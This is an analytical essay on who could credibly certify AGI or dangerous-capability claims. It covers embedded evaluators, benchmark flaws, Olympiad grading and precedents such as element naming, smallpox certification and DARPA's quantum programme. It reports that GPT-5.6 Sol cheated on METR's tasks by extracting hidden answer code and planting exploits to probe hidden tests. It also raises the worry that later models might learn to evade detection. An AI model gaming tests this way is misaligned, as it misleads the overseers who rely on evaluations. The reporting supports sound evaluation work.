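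Mathematicians could answer many of the remaining questions with a week's access to an early interface. They could bring 50 unpublished problems, give the model one attempt at each with a fixed amount of computing power, and publish every result. They would need other tests for abilities outside mathematics, and training records to see whether OpenAI had prepared the model for similar problems.

### The pledges of September 2026

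On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside the company with continuing access to its models and staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give its evaluators "employee-like access". Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI soon endorsed their "editorial independence".

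Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. A short delay is reasonable when a report would help attackers, but would be much harder to justify for a finding that a model was or wasn't AGI.

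Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how Faculty would report its findings.

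Reuters' sources said both developers were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only the ability to redact confidential information, not to approve full reports.

OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers around that time. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right, but either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell an evaluator.

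OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| Assessor | Subject | Length | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months, with six people | OpenAI approves which staff it can interview and may ask for redactions |
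| METR | Unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results | No length announced | One training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | It can't publish results about models used only internally |
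| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | No length announced | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

These agreements give outsiders much more access than a public interface does. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo is allowed to say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something an employee said, and to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer, when METR and Redwood could not independently disclose redactions.

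The agreements still fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

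OpenAI presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord. That is plausible, because the accord calls for much less than Altman promised. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None is meant to determine whether a model has reached a capability level or AGI, either.

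### Why developers restrict access

Developers worry that evaluators will take trade secrets to a competitor, and the risk is real. But developers already trust employees who may later join a competitor. Anthropic, for example, lets at least 200 employees read its full risk reports. An evaluator bound by similar confidentiality rules isn't obviously more dangerous, although a small organisation that examines several developers could learn the secrets of all of them.

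Reuters reports that the developers discussed having staff watch evaluators and banning evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. A ban would reduce leaks but make qualified evaluators scarcer. METR, for example, was investigating incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Employees are also less likely to criticise their company to an evaluator when a colleague is watching.

Certifiers may need information that could help a developer's competitors, such as how much computing power a training run used. Without that figure, they may be unable to judge whether a result came from a better model or a larger budget. If the published report redacts such information, an outside reader with no commercial ties to either side could read the full version and state publicly whether the redactions affect the verdict.

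Security is a stronger reason for restrictions. Every extra person or device with access to a model gives thieves another opportunity to steal it, and a version without safeguards could help someone attack computers or make a weapon. METR and Redwood's review showed that outsiders can avoid much of this risk by working on-site with the developer's devices. AISI's work in 2025 suggests that a government institute can handle versions without safeguards. Certifiers can also report that a model has a dangerous ability without publishing instructions for using it.

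Evaluators with deep access can still reach the wrong verdict. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to ensure test results apply outside the test setting. A developer could fairly ask whether several months of employee-like access would produce better conclusions than a few weeks with a good interface.

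### What would settle the dispute

Developers and evaluators could answer that question with an experiment. Two teams would examine the same model, one with three weeks on an early interface and the other with several months, training records and unrestricted interviews. Each team would write down its verdict before they compared results. If the verdicts agreed across several models, developers would have a good case for offering only the more limited access. Certifiers could reasonably insist on fuller access if the second team kept finding abilities that the first had missed.

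Certifiers could insist on some terms without waiting for the results. The developer should name the exact version its claim covers and supply it with its safeguards off. The certifier should choose the tests, publish its conclusion without the developer's approval and list every request the developer refused. OpenAI already asks for part of this in its own guidance, where it wants evaluation reports to specify what claim a test was designed to examine.

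Those terms would let a company prove it has AGI, but outsiders still couldn't check a company's claim that it has nothing more capable than the models it has shown. To check that claim, they would need a reliable account of all the company's computing power. None of the November agreements provides one, so the public mostly has to trust the company until a certifier has that account.

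## How much evidence a declaration should need

A certifier with complete access to a developer's models would still have to decide how much evidence is enough. It could declare that a system has reached a level when it hasn't, or refuse to declare it when it has. Requiring more evidence makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common, so the right amount depends on which mistake does more damage.

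### The burden of proof for different purposes

Suppose a certifier thinks there is a probability p that a system has reached a level. A mistaken declaration would cost E, and a mistaken refusal would cost L. Declaring has an expected cost of (1 − p)E and refusing has an expected cost of pL, so declaring is the cheaper choice when

p > E / (E + L)

For a safety level, L is usually much larger than E. If unnecessary safeguards would cost $100 million and a dangerous model without them would do $10 billion of damage, the certifier should declare if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 1% (0.1 ÷ 10.1). This reasoning supports the developers' "cannot rule out" ratings. But such a low threshold can make the rating less informative, because if danger gets harder to rule out with each generation, every new model will receive the same rating.

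In a contract, a mistaken verdict in either direction moves money from one company to the other, so the two mistakes cost about the same and the formula gives a bar of roughly one half. Courts use much the same standard in ordinary civil cases, where the party making a claim generally has to show that it is more likely true than not. It would have been unreasonable for OpenAI to stop paying Microsoft just because nobody could rule out AGI. If a verdict would end a right permanently, the companies might want a bar well above one half, since they couldn't easily undo a mistake.

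A scientific claim should also need positive proof. A model that is an AGI will still be one after six months of further tests, whereas a false announcement can mislead other researchers for years. A developer may want to announce before a competitor does, but that is no reason for anyone else to accept weaker evidence.

A company can be right to treat a model as dangerous based on results that are not yet strong enough for a scientist to call it dangerous. It is therefore a mistake to cite the company's precaution as proof that the model is dangerous.

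### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A model's time horizon, as METR measures it, is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, on a set of software tasks. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also put exploits into its interim submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

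METR's result depended almost entirely on how it scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None published |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

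Each way of handling a cheating attempt has a flaw. Counting it as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with a different skill from the one the task was meant to measure. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR did not consider any of the three resulting figures robust.

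Suppose a policy attached some consequence to a time horizon of 30 hours. METR's usual method gives an estimate well below that, so the model would not meet a standard that required positive proof. But the interval around the estimate extends to 40 hours, so a safety rule that applies whenever a level can't be ruled out would take effect. If cheating counts as success, the model easily passes under either rule. A developer that could decide how to count cheating after seeing the results could therefore decide whether the model passes.

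METR nonetheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This evidence is sensible for an ordinary new model but much weaker for one that breaks from the trend, which is the kind a safety rule most needs to catch.

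The terms of the work also limit how much readers can rely on it. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that rested on confidential information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

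METR found the model's misbehaviour slightly reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. So a certifier can't assume that a test with no detected cheating is better evidence than one with a lot of it.

### When the test is faulty

METR at least had reason to trust its tasks. Other testers have found serious faults in well-known benchmarks only after developers had quoted the scores for months or years.

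In SWE-bench Verified, a model has to fix real bugs in public software projects, and hidden tests check each fix. OpenAI built this 500-task version in 2024 after three software engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks. It later had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these tasks were flawed, in most cases because the hidden tests could reject a correct fix. One test, for example, required a new function to be named `get_annotation`, a name the instructions never mentioned.

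The other fault raised scores, because the tasks come from public code and models may have seen the solutions in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test whether they had memorized the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem word for word. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

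These faults would have made a high pass mark meaningless. OpenAI found about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the set. A model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, even if it solved every other task. If a contract had required 90%, the models most likely to pass would have been those that had memorized the solutions.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. By July it had retracted that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes how an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, with a researcher making the final judgment, and found 200 broken. Human engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% of the public set.

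The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would have scored at most 70%, so at least ten points of the top score came from broken tasks. Some tests accepted incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories.

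Repeating the test would not have revealed these faults. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) says it had reproduced OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro to check its own setup. Two organisations can get identical scores on a bad test, so someone has to read the tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set this way and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Its author raised the problem with the test's maintainers but got no reply.

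FrontierMath had a similar problem, although expert mathematicians had written and vetted it. In May 2026, when the benchmark was about 18 months old, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives a final figure of 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

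The correction raised scores but left the ranking of models largely the same, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a vendor's blog post. If that is right, a faulty test may still be good enough for comparing models but not for deciding whether one has passed. If errors in the answer key lowered every model's score by ten points, the best model would still come first, but one that should have scored 85% would score 75% and fail a pass mark of 80%.

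### Who marked the Olympiad papers

Google DeepMind and OpenAI gave the same kind of evidence to different judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each company had an experimental model attempt the six problems and claimed 35 out of 42 points. The two models solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025).

*Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's answers by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI recruited three former medallists to mark its model's proofs. According to an OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison, they worked independently, and all three had to agree on the final scores.

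Scientific American reports that a gold medal required at least 35 points. Each problem is worth seven, so both companies needed full marks on all five problems they solved. If a strict marker had deducted one point for a gap in a proof, the result would have been a silver medal.

According to TechRepublic's *Did OpenAI Win Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad?*, Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's entry, objected that OpenAI's markers had not followed the official guidelines and that nobody could verify the company's claim to a gold medal. Luong had an obvious interest in saying so, but it is fair to ask for a marker the company did not choose. OpenAI did put the proofs online, where any mathematician could mark them again, and *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* says the grading was reportedly blind.

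Official marking established less than Google DeepMind's headline suggested. Luong and Lockhart acknowledge that the organisers confirmed the answers but did not validate the system, the process or the model. The news agency AFP reported in *Humans beat AI gold-level score at top maths contest* (2025) that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Google DeepMind had also given its model good solutions to other problems and hints on how to approach olympiad questions.

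Those conditions matter if someone claims that a model can do what a student does. The mathematician Emily Riehl points out in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that AI systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compares this to several students working separately and handing in only the best paper.

Outsiders can control the conditions if they run the models themselves. MathArena, an independent project, tests released models on problems from new competitions, which the models can't have seen in training. *MathArena* (2025) reports that the models scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. Accounts of the results still differ. Riehl writes that none of the five models produced a completely correct solution, while Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one problem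 when MathArena took the best of its four attempts.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their models had scored full marks at that year's olympiad, a result only seven of the 666 students achieved. Xiaohongshu said it had allowed no human intervention and submitted its answers to the organisers for grading. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* quotes both companies but includes no confirmation from the organisers and doesn't report who marked Huawei's answers. It also reports that an American investor gave the problems to four other models and said on LinkedIn that all four scored 42, which is full marks. Such a score was plausible by then, so readers had less reason to doubt these claims than those of 2025, but the evidence they were given was weaker.

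First Proof, a test held in June 2026, was better organised. Its organisers collected unpublished research problems from mathematicians and paid experts to mark the answers over two days at Harvard (Scientific American, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*). A proof with minor flaws could count as basically correct. The best model scored 6 out of 10 (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). But with only ten problems, changing the mark on one borderline proof changes the score by ten percentage points.

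### What a standard has to specify

A standard of evidence should fix the criterion and the scoring before anyone sees a result. METR had a usual method for handling cheating, so its 11.3-hour figure deserves more weight than the other two figures. The standard should also specify who runs the test and under what conditions, since Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% on the same games with another.

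A declaration should then require someone else to repeat the test. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the hardest FrontierMath problems, the model solved six each time and eight different problems in all. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight were among the 20 problems OpenAI had no access to, and three were among the 28 it could see. GPT-5 Pro therefore did better on the problems OpenAI couldn't see, which is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's access, though the numbers are very small.

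If the claim is that an AI system matches people, the standard has to specify which people, how much time they get, and how many attempts. It also needs a rule for handling cheating and leaked answers.

Developers and critics should both be able to reply before a verdict takes effect, because a developer may know that the harness handicapped its model and a critic may have found that the tasks are broken. Someone must also be able to withdraw a verdict if the test turns out to be faulty. A contract that triggered a payment based on the old FrontierMath scores would have needed a term on whether the payment had to be returned.

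The main certifiers answer these questions very differently:

| Question | OpenAI's safety framework | ARC Prize | Metaculus | European Commission | A court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the criterion fixed in advance? | Yes, but OpenAI can revise it | The scoring is, but no score counts as AGI | Yes, and anyone can read it | Yes, though the Commission can change the computing threshold | As far as the contract or law defines it |
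| Who runs the tests? | OpenAI's staff, sometimes with outsiders | ARC Prize | Anyone; a developer's credible statement may be enough | The provider | Experts for each side, or neutral ones |
| Does anyone repeat them? | Only if OpenAI gives access | One run per setting; the hidden tasks stay private | Not required | Not required | Each side can challenge the other's results |
| Is there a comparison with people? | Not for Critical cyber ability | Yes, with members of the public | Yes, in the Turing test and the SAT | No, with the most advanced models | If the contract or law calls for one |
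| What happens about cheating or leaks? | Staff decide case by case | It looks for leaks and can ban a developer | A limit on SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can't check | A count of operations leaves little room for either | Cross-examination may expose them |
| Who can reply? | Company leaders and the board | Developers, informally | Disputes go to the question's author and two experts | The provider, first to the Commission and then in court | Both sides |
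| Who can withdraw a verdict? | The board | ARC Prize, if a developer manipulated the result | The question doesn't specify | The Commission, on new grounds after six months, or a court | A higher court |

ARC Prize controls its tests well, but developers have no formal way to appeal. Courts and the Commission have proper appeals and rely on measurements made by others. The table leaves out the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI planned because the companies published little about it.

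### What would settle the dispute

No test can determine how much delay people should accept to avoid a given risk. Choosing values for E and L is partly a matter of judgment, and the people who bear the consequences should have a say in that choice.

Certifiers could estimate how often a standard produces the wrong verdict by recording a probability with every verdict, then examining the same models again a year later with better tests. Suppose only one in 20 models rated "cannot rule out" turned out to have reached the level. Those ratings would still have been worthwhile, by the formula above, if missing a dangerous model is more than 19 times as bad as putting protections on a harmless one.

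Certifiers could also send the same evidence to several panels that don't know one another's verdicts. If the panels divided evenly because they read the criterion differently, more testing would waste money, and someone would need to rewrite the criterion. If they disagreed only about cheating, as three panels with METR's data might, a rule on cheating would be enough.

Both exercises need developers to keep old models and test records available. Developers would have to include the models they judged to be below a threshold, because mistaken refusals to declare can only be found among those models.

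## What bodies that rule on scientific and technical milestones have achieved

No panel has ever ruled on AGI, so nobody knows how often one would be wrong or whether the losing side would accept its verdict. Other fields have appointed bodies to decide whether a laboratory has made a new element or a disease has been eradicated, and some have been ruling for decades. These few cases can't give a success rate, because people tend to forget the bodies that failed early, but they do show what persuaded the losing sides to accept the rulings.

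### Proof that an element exists

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, so two laboratories that both claim to have made element 105 agree on what element 105 is. They disagree only about who has proved they made it. Physicists make the heaviest elements by firing one kind of nucleus at another. Years of work may produce a single atom, which can decay in a fraction of a second.

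In the late 1980s the international unions of chemists and physicists, IUPAC and IUPAP, appointed a working group to settle competing claims from laboratories in Berkeley, Dubna and Darmstadt to have discovered new elements. *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Provisional Report)* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the group met at all three laboratories, published its criteria in 1991 and applied them in 1992. The laboratories criticised the group's conclusions, and the two sides never reached agreement.

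The unions then spent years consulting the laboratories about credit and names. In 1994 the chemists decided that no element should be named after a living person, which would have blocked Berkeley's choice of seaborgium for element 106, since Glenn Seaborg was still alive. The final list of 1997 dropped that rule and included dubnium, after Dubna, and hassium, after Hesse, the German state that includes Darmstadt. The list honoured all three laboratories, and they accepted it. The experts' findings settled the matter only after this negotiation.

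Four later working parties used the 1991 criteria to assign credit for discovering elements 110 to 118. Nobody from a laboratory with a claim under review could serve on them. The laboratories involved accepted every decision.

Element 118 shows the value of waiting for confirmation. In 1999 Berkeley physicists announced that they had detected three decay chains from it. Laboratories in other countries repeated the experiment and found nothing, and Berkeley couldn't reproduce the result either. Its physicists then rechecked the original data and found that the chains weren't there. Berkeley withdrew the claim in 2001, and an investigation concluded that one member of the team had fabricated the evidence.

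The working party had not endorsed the claim, and it was slow to endorse claims even when the data were good. In *On the Claims for Discovery of Elements 110, 111, 112, 114, 116* (Karol, Nakahara and colleagues, 2003), it credited element 111 to a German team but wanted more confirmation for elements 112, 114 and 116, although it thought the data were of high quality. Those three got their names in 2010 and 2012. A panel that had ruled within weeks of Berkeley's announcement might well have added a fabricated discovery to the periodic table, because it would have had only the team's own data.

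The panel that sat from 2012 to 2016 handled its cases less well. An atom of element 117 becomes element 115 when it loses two protons, so the panel compared decays that began with 117 against decays that began with 115. If the two sets matched, each would support the other. Physicists at Lund University in Sweden warned the panel in February 2015 that a match was very unlikely. According to Scientific American's *The Battle behind the Periodic Table's Latest Additions*, panel members shared some of the concern but thought no other kind of evidence was available, and they recognized the discovery of both elements.

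The chemists' union announced the results on December 30, 2015, before its executive committee had approved them and without showing them to the physicists' union. It had sent the panel's findings for scientific review mainly to the laboratories that had made the claims. One of the Russian reviewers said he had assumed that he was only checking facts and figures and that independent experts were doing the rest of the review.

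At a meeting in Sweden in May 2016, most of the scientists present voted to delay naming the elements, and some of the Russian researchers walked out. The unions announced the names the next month anyway. They have since agreed that their presidents must both see a panel's findings and commission independent reviews before any joint announcement.

The names are still in the periodic table, partly because most of the experts the physicists' president consulted thought the conclusions were probably sound, and partly because chemists need a single table and nobody else was offering one. Even critics such as Claes Fahlander at Lund expected later experiments to support the two elements.

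Fahlander then joined the group that revised the criteria, alongside Sigurd Hofmann from Darmstadt and Sergey Dmitriev, who directed the laboratory in Dubna. The unions allowed this because the group was not judging any claims. The choice is defensible because few other people understand the methods, but a laboratory that helps write the criteria could favour the techniques it is good at.

The revised criteria, published in final form in *On the discovery of new elements (IUPAC/IUPAP Report)* (Hofmann, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2020), still leave a lot to judgment. Chemistry World's *Rules for element discovery get superheavy revamp* quotes the group as saying that it could not provide a checklist "where the number of fulfilled criteria decides on the discovery". A panel on AGI is unlikely to be able to provide one either.

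### Proof that a disease has gone

A claim that smallpox no longer exists resembles a developer's claim that it has no AGI, because a single hidden case would disprove either one. The World Health Organization (WHO) ran the eradication campaign, so it had much to gain from announcing success. *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the WHO's history of the campaign, explains that advice on certification "needed to be, and to be seen to be, independent" of the staff who had worked on eradication.

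The WHO had used its own evaluation teams to certify areas as free of malaria, but for smallpox it brought in outside scientists. International commissions visited countries where the disease had been common, starting in South America in 1973. They read the records and travelled to areas they chose themselves. Each commission had to be satisfied that nobody had caught smallpox in the country for at least two years. It also had to be satisfied that the country's surveillance would have found any case, because otherwise a country could have qualified by failing to look for cases.

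The two-year wait was based on the biology of smallpox. The virus has no animal host, most infections cause an unmistakable rash, and each infected person passes the virus on within about two or three weeks. Even at three weeks per infection, a chain of transmission lasting two years would have included about 35 successive infections (730 days ÷ 21), any of which could have revealed it. The WHO also offered a $1,000 reward to anyone who reported a genuine case.

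The last person to catch smallpox naturally fell ill in Somalia in October 1977. In 1978 a woman in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory, but this didn't restart the waiting period for certification, because the commissions were certifying the end of natural transmission. WHO's *Smallpox* describes the Global Commission that made the final ruling as an independent panel of scientists from 19 nations. The commission certified eradication on December 9, 1979, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *WHO commemorates the 40th anniversary of smallpox eradication* (2019). The World Health Assembly declared the world free of smallpox the following May, and nobody has found a natural case since.

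Smallpox was easy to identify, even for a village health worker with only a photograph for reference, so the difficult part was getting access to the places that had to be checked. An AGI certifier could use the same method, including inspecting places of its own choosing and rewarding anyone who finds evidence that its verdict is wrong, but it would need a sign of AGI as recognisable as the smallpox rash.

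### Ruling late

A committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, decides when American recessions begin and end. It has no formula. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months, and it allows an extreme result on one of these criteria to make up for a weak one on another. The 2020 decline lasted only two months, but the committee counted it as a recession because it was so deep and widespread.

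This definition is vaguer than several proposed for AGI, yet people accept the results. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* calls the committee "the generally recognized arbiter" of the dates. The committee has not had to change a date since it began work in 1978.

The committee achieves this by waiting until it has no doubt that a turning point has occurred. Since 1980, its announcements have come four to 21 months after the event, with an average of about seven months for the start of a recession and 15 for the end. The recessions of 1990 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had begun.

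A mechanical rule can be slower than a committee's judgement. Newspapers often define a recession as two consecutive quarters of falling output. In December 2008, the committee announced that a recession had begun a year earlier. According to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, official figures at the time still showed higher output in the first half of 2008 than at the end of 2007. The government later revised those figures, but under the two-quarter rule, the committee would have had to wait another year and a half.

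Long delays by the NBER committee that dates recessions do little harm because few consequences depend on its rulings. American law extends unemployment benefits automatically when unemployment in a state is high enough, whatever the committee has decided. The stakes are mostly political, and the committee's members, whom the NBER's president appoints, gain no money from choosing one date over another.

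The NBER also took a long time to earn its position. It published its first business cycle dates in 1929, and for three decades economists used them because they were good, though they were free to ignore them. The US Department of Commerce began printing the dates in 1961, at first without endorsing them.

The Clay Mathematics Institute leaves even less to its own judges when deciding who has solved one of its seven prize problems. It doesn't accept submissions. It considers an award only after the solution has appeared in a reputable refereed outlet, at least two years have passed since publication, and mathematicians in general have accepted the solution. OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in September 2026, so even if the proof had been published immediately, the institute could not have considered a prize before September 2028.

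The institute has awarded one of the seven prizes. Grigori Perelman posted the first part of his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in November 2002 and never sent it to a journal. Other mathematicians spent years checking the proof and published their own accounts with the details filled in. The institute announced the award in March 2010, and Perelman turned it down.

The institute avoids having to overrule anyone by waiting for general acceptance. This works because mathematicians eventually agree about whether a proof is correct. An AGI certifier that adopted the same rule might wait forever, since researchers could agree on every test result and still disagree about what AGI means.

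### A vote on a definition

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) had no formal definition of a planet in 2005, when astronomers announced the discovery of Eris, a body about as large as Pluto. Either Eris was a tenth planet or Pluto's status was in doubt, so astronomers tried to agree on a definition first.

A committee of the International Astronomical Union proposed on August 16, 2006 that any round body orbiting the Sun should count as a planet unless it was a moon. That would have immediately raised the number of planets from nine to twelve. Many astronomers at the union's meeting in Prague objected, and eight days later they voted for a stricter definition. It also required a planet to have cleared its neighbourhood of other bodies of similar size, so Pluto, which had not, no longer qualified.

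Just over 400 of the union's roughly 9,000 members voted, because most had not come to Prague or had already left. Several hundred scientists signed a petition rejecting the result. Some planetary scientists still call Pluto a planet because they think a body's geology matters more than its orbit. They also complain that "cleared its neighbourhood" is vague, since asteroids share the orbits of Earth and Jupiter.

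The vote nonetheless changed how many planets almost everybody says there are. Textbooks and museums went from nine planets to eight within a few years. The IAU had this influence because it had been naming celestial objects since 1919, and publishers wanted a single number to print.

Of these precedents, the Pluto decision is the closest to AGI, because people agreed on the facts and disagreed only about which of them should count. It suggests that a body with enough standing can change how people use a word without persuading its opponents. But those opponents had nothing to lose by continuing to use the word as before. Under the October 2025 terms between Microsoft and OpenAI, a verdict on AGI could have ended payments of perhaps $14 billion a year. A party that lost that much after a close vote of a few hundred people would probably have gone to court.

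### Examiners who see confidential designs

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, is trying to find out whether any company can build a useful quantum computer by 2033. It calls a machine "utility-scale" if the value of its computations exceeds its cost. Companies make large claims about these machines and keep many details secret, which is much the same difficulty an AGI certifier would face.

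DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, which it launched in 2024, examines each company in three stages. DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026) sets out the procedure:

| Stage | What government testers examine | Expected length | Most that DARPA will pay one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whether the design for a full machine is plausible | 6 months | $1 million |
| B | The plan for building it, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | About 12 months | $15 million |
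| C | Components, prototypes and the final design | About 36 months | $300 million |

DARPA decides which companies to invite to the next stage, and it intends to start negotiating with them before the current stage ends so that work can continue without a break. Scrutiny increases with each stage, so nobody has to rule on a finished quantum computer from a single set of documents. In Stage C, DARPA will pay at most half of what the company spends on the project each year, so the company has to keep risking its own money on the design.

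Testers sign conflict-of-interest and confidentiality agreements. DARPA has told applicants that an organisation paid to help with testing may be unable to enter a machine of its own and may have to disclose its role when it bids for other government work on quantum computers.

The companies are building machines that have little in common. In TechTarget's *DARPA quantum computing benchmark test seeks 'utility scale'*, Joe Altepeter, who then managed the programme, called quantum computing "the Wild West" because approaches as different as trapped ions and particles of light need different measurements. DARPA compares each company with its own goal and doesn't rank them against one another. An AGI certifier could similarly accept different kinds of system if each met the same final criterion.

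By October 8, 2026, the programme had evaluated more than 20 organisations. DARPA listed two companies, including Google, as active in Stage A, seven in Stage B and six in Stage C, the final stage. The list leaves out companies that have finished one stage but not yet signed a contract for the next. Microsoft and PsiQuantum had reached Stage C through an earlier pilot, according to DARPA's *Stage B Selection*. IBM, IonQ, Atom Computing and Diraq joined them on October 7, according to The Vanguard USA's *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*. DARPA thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will succeed by 2033.

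None of the companies has yet built a utility-scale machine, so DARPA has shown that it can get access but not yet that it can deliver a final verdict. Its criterion may also cause trouble later, because DARPA will generally measure the value of computations in dollars and expects companies to propose how to calculate it for their own machines. Suppose a quantum computer costs $1 billion and does calculations worth $1.2 billion, but an ordinary supercomputer could have done most of them for $300 million. DARPA would have to decide whether the machine's value was $1.2 billion or closer to the $300 million that a customer would otherwise have paid.

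Companies already treat progress through the stages as an endorsement. IonQ called its promotion to Stage C "a significant vote of confidence" in its technology. Microsoft went further and used its progress to defend disputed results. The physicist Henry Legg argued in *Nature* that signals Microsoft had attributed to a new kind of qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer, might only be noise. In Scientific American's *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft’s ‘topological qubit’ doesn’t hold up*, a Microsoft executive stood by the results and cited DARPA, whose experts had evaluated the company's public and proprietary results before moving it to the final phase.

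DARPA reports its findings mainly to other parts of the US government, so physicists can't tell whether the confidential evidence answers Legg's objection. The testers may have good grounds for their confidence, but a secret review can settle the question only for those who can read it. Such a review is enough for DARPA to decide how to spend its own budget, whereas a public ruling on AGI would also have to persuade competitors and regulators.

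Companies open their designs to DARPA partly for the money, which would attract AI developers less. If unconfirmed reports of OpenAI's revenue are right, the company makes $300 million in sales in about a day and a half.

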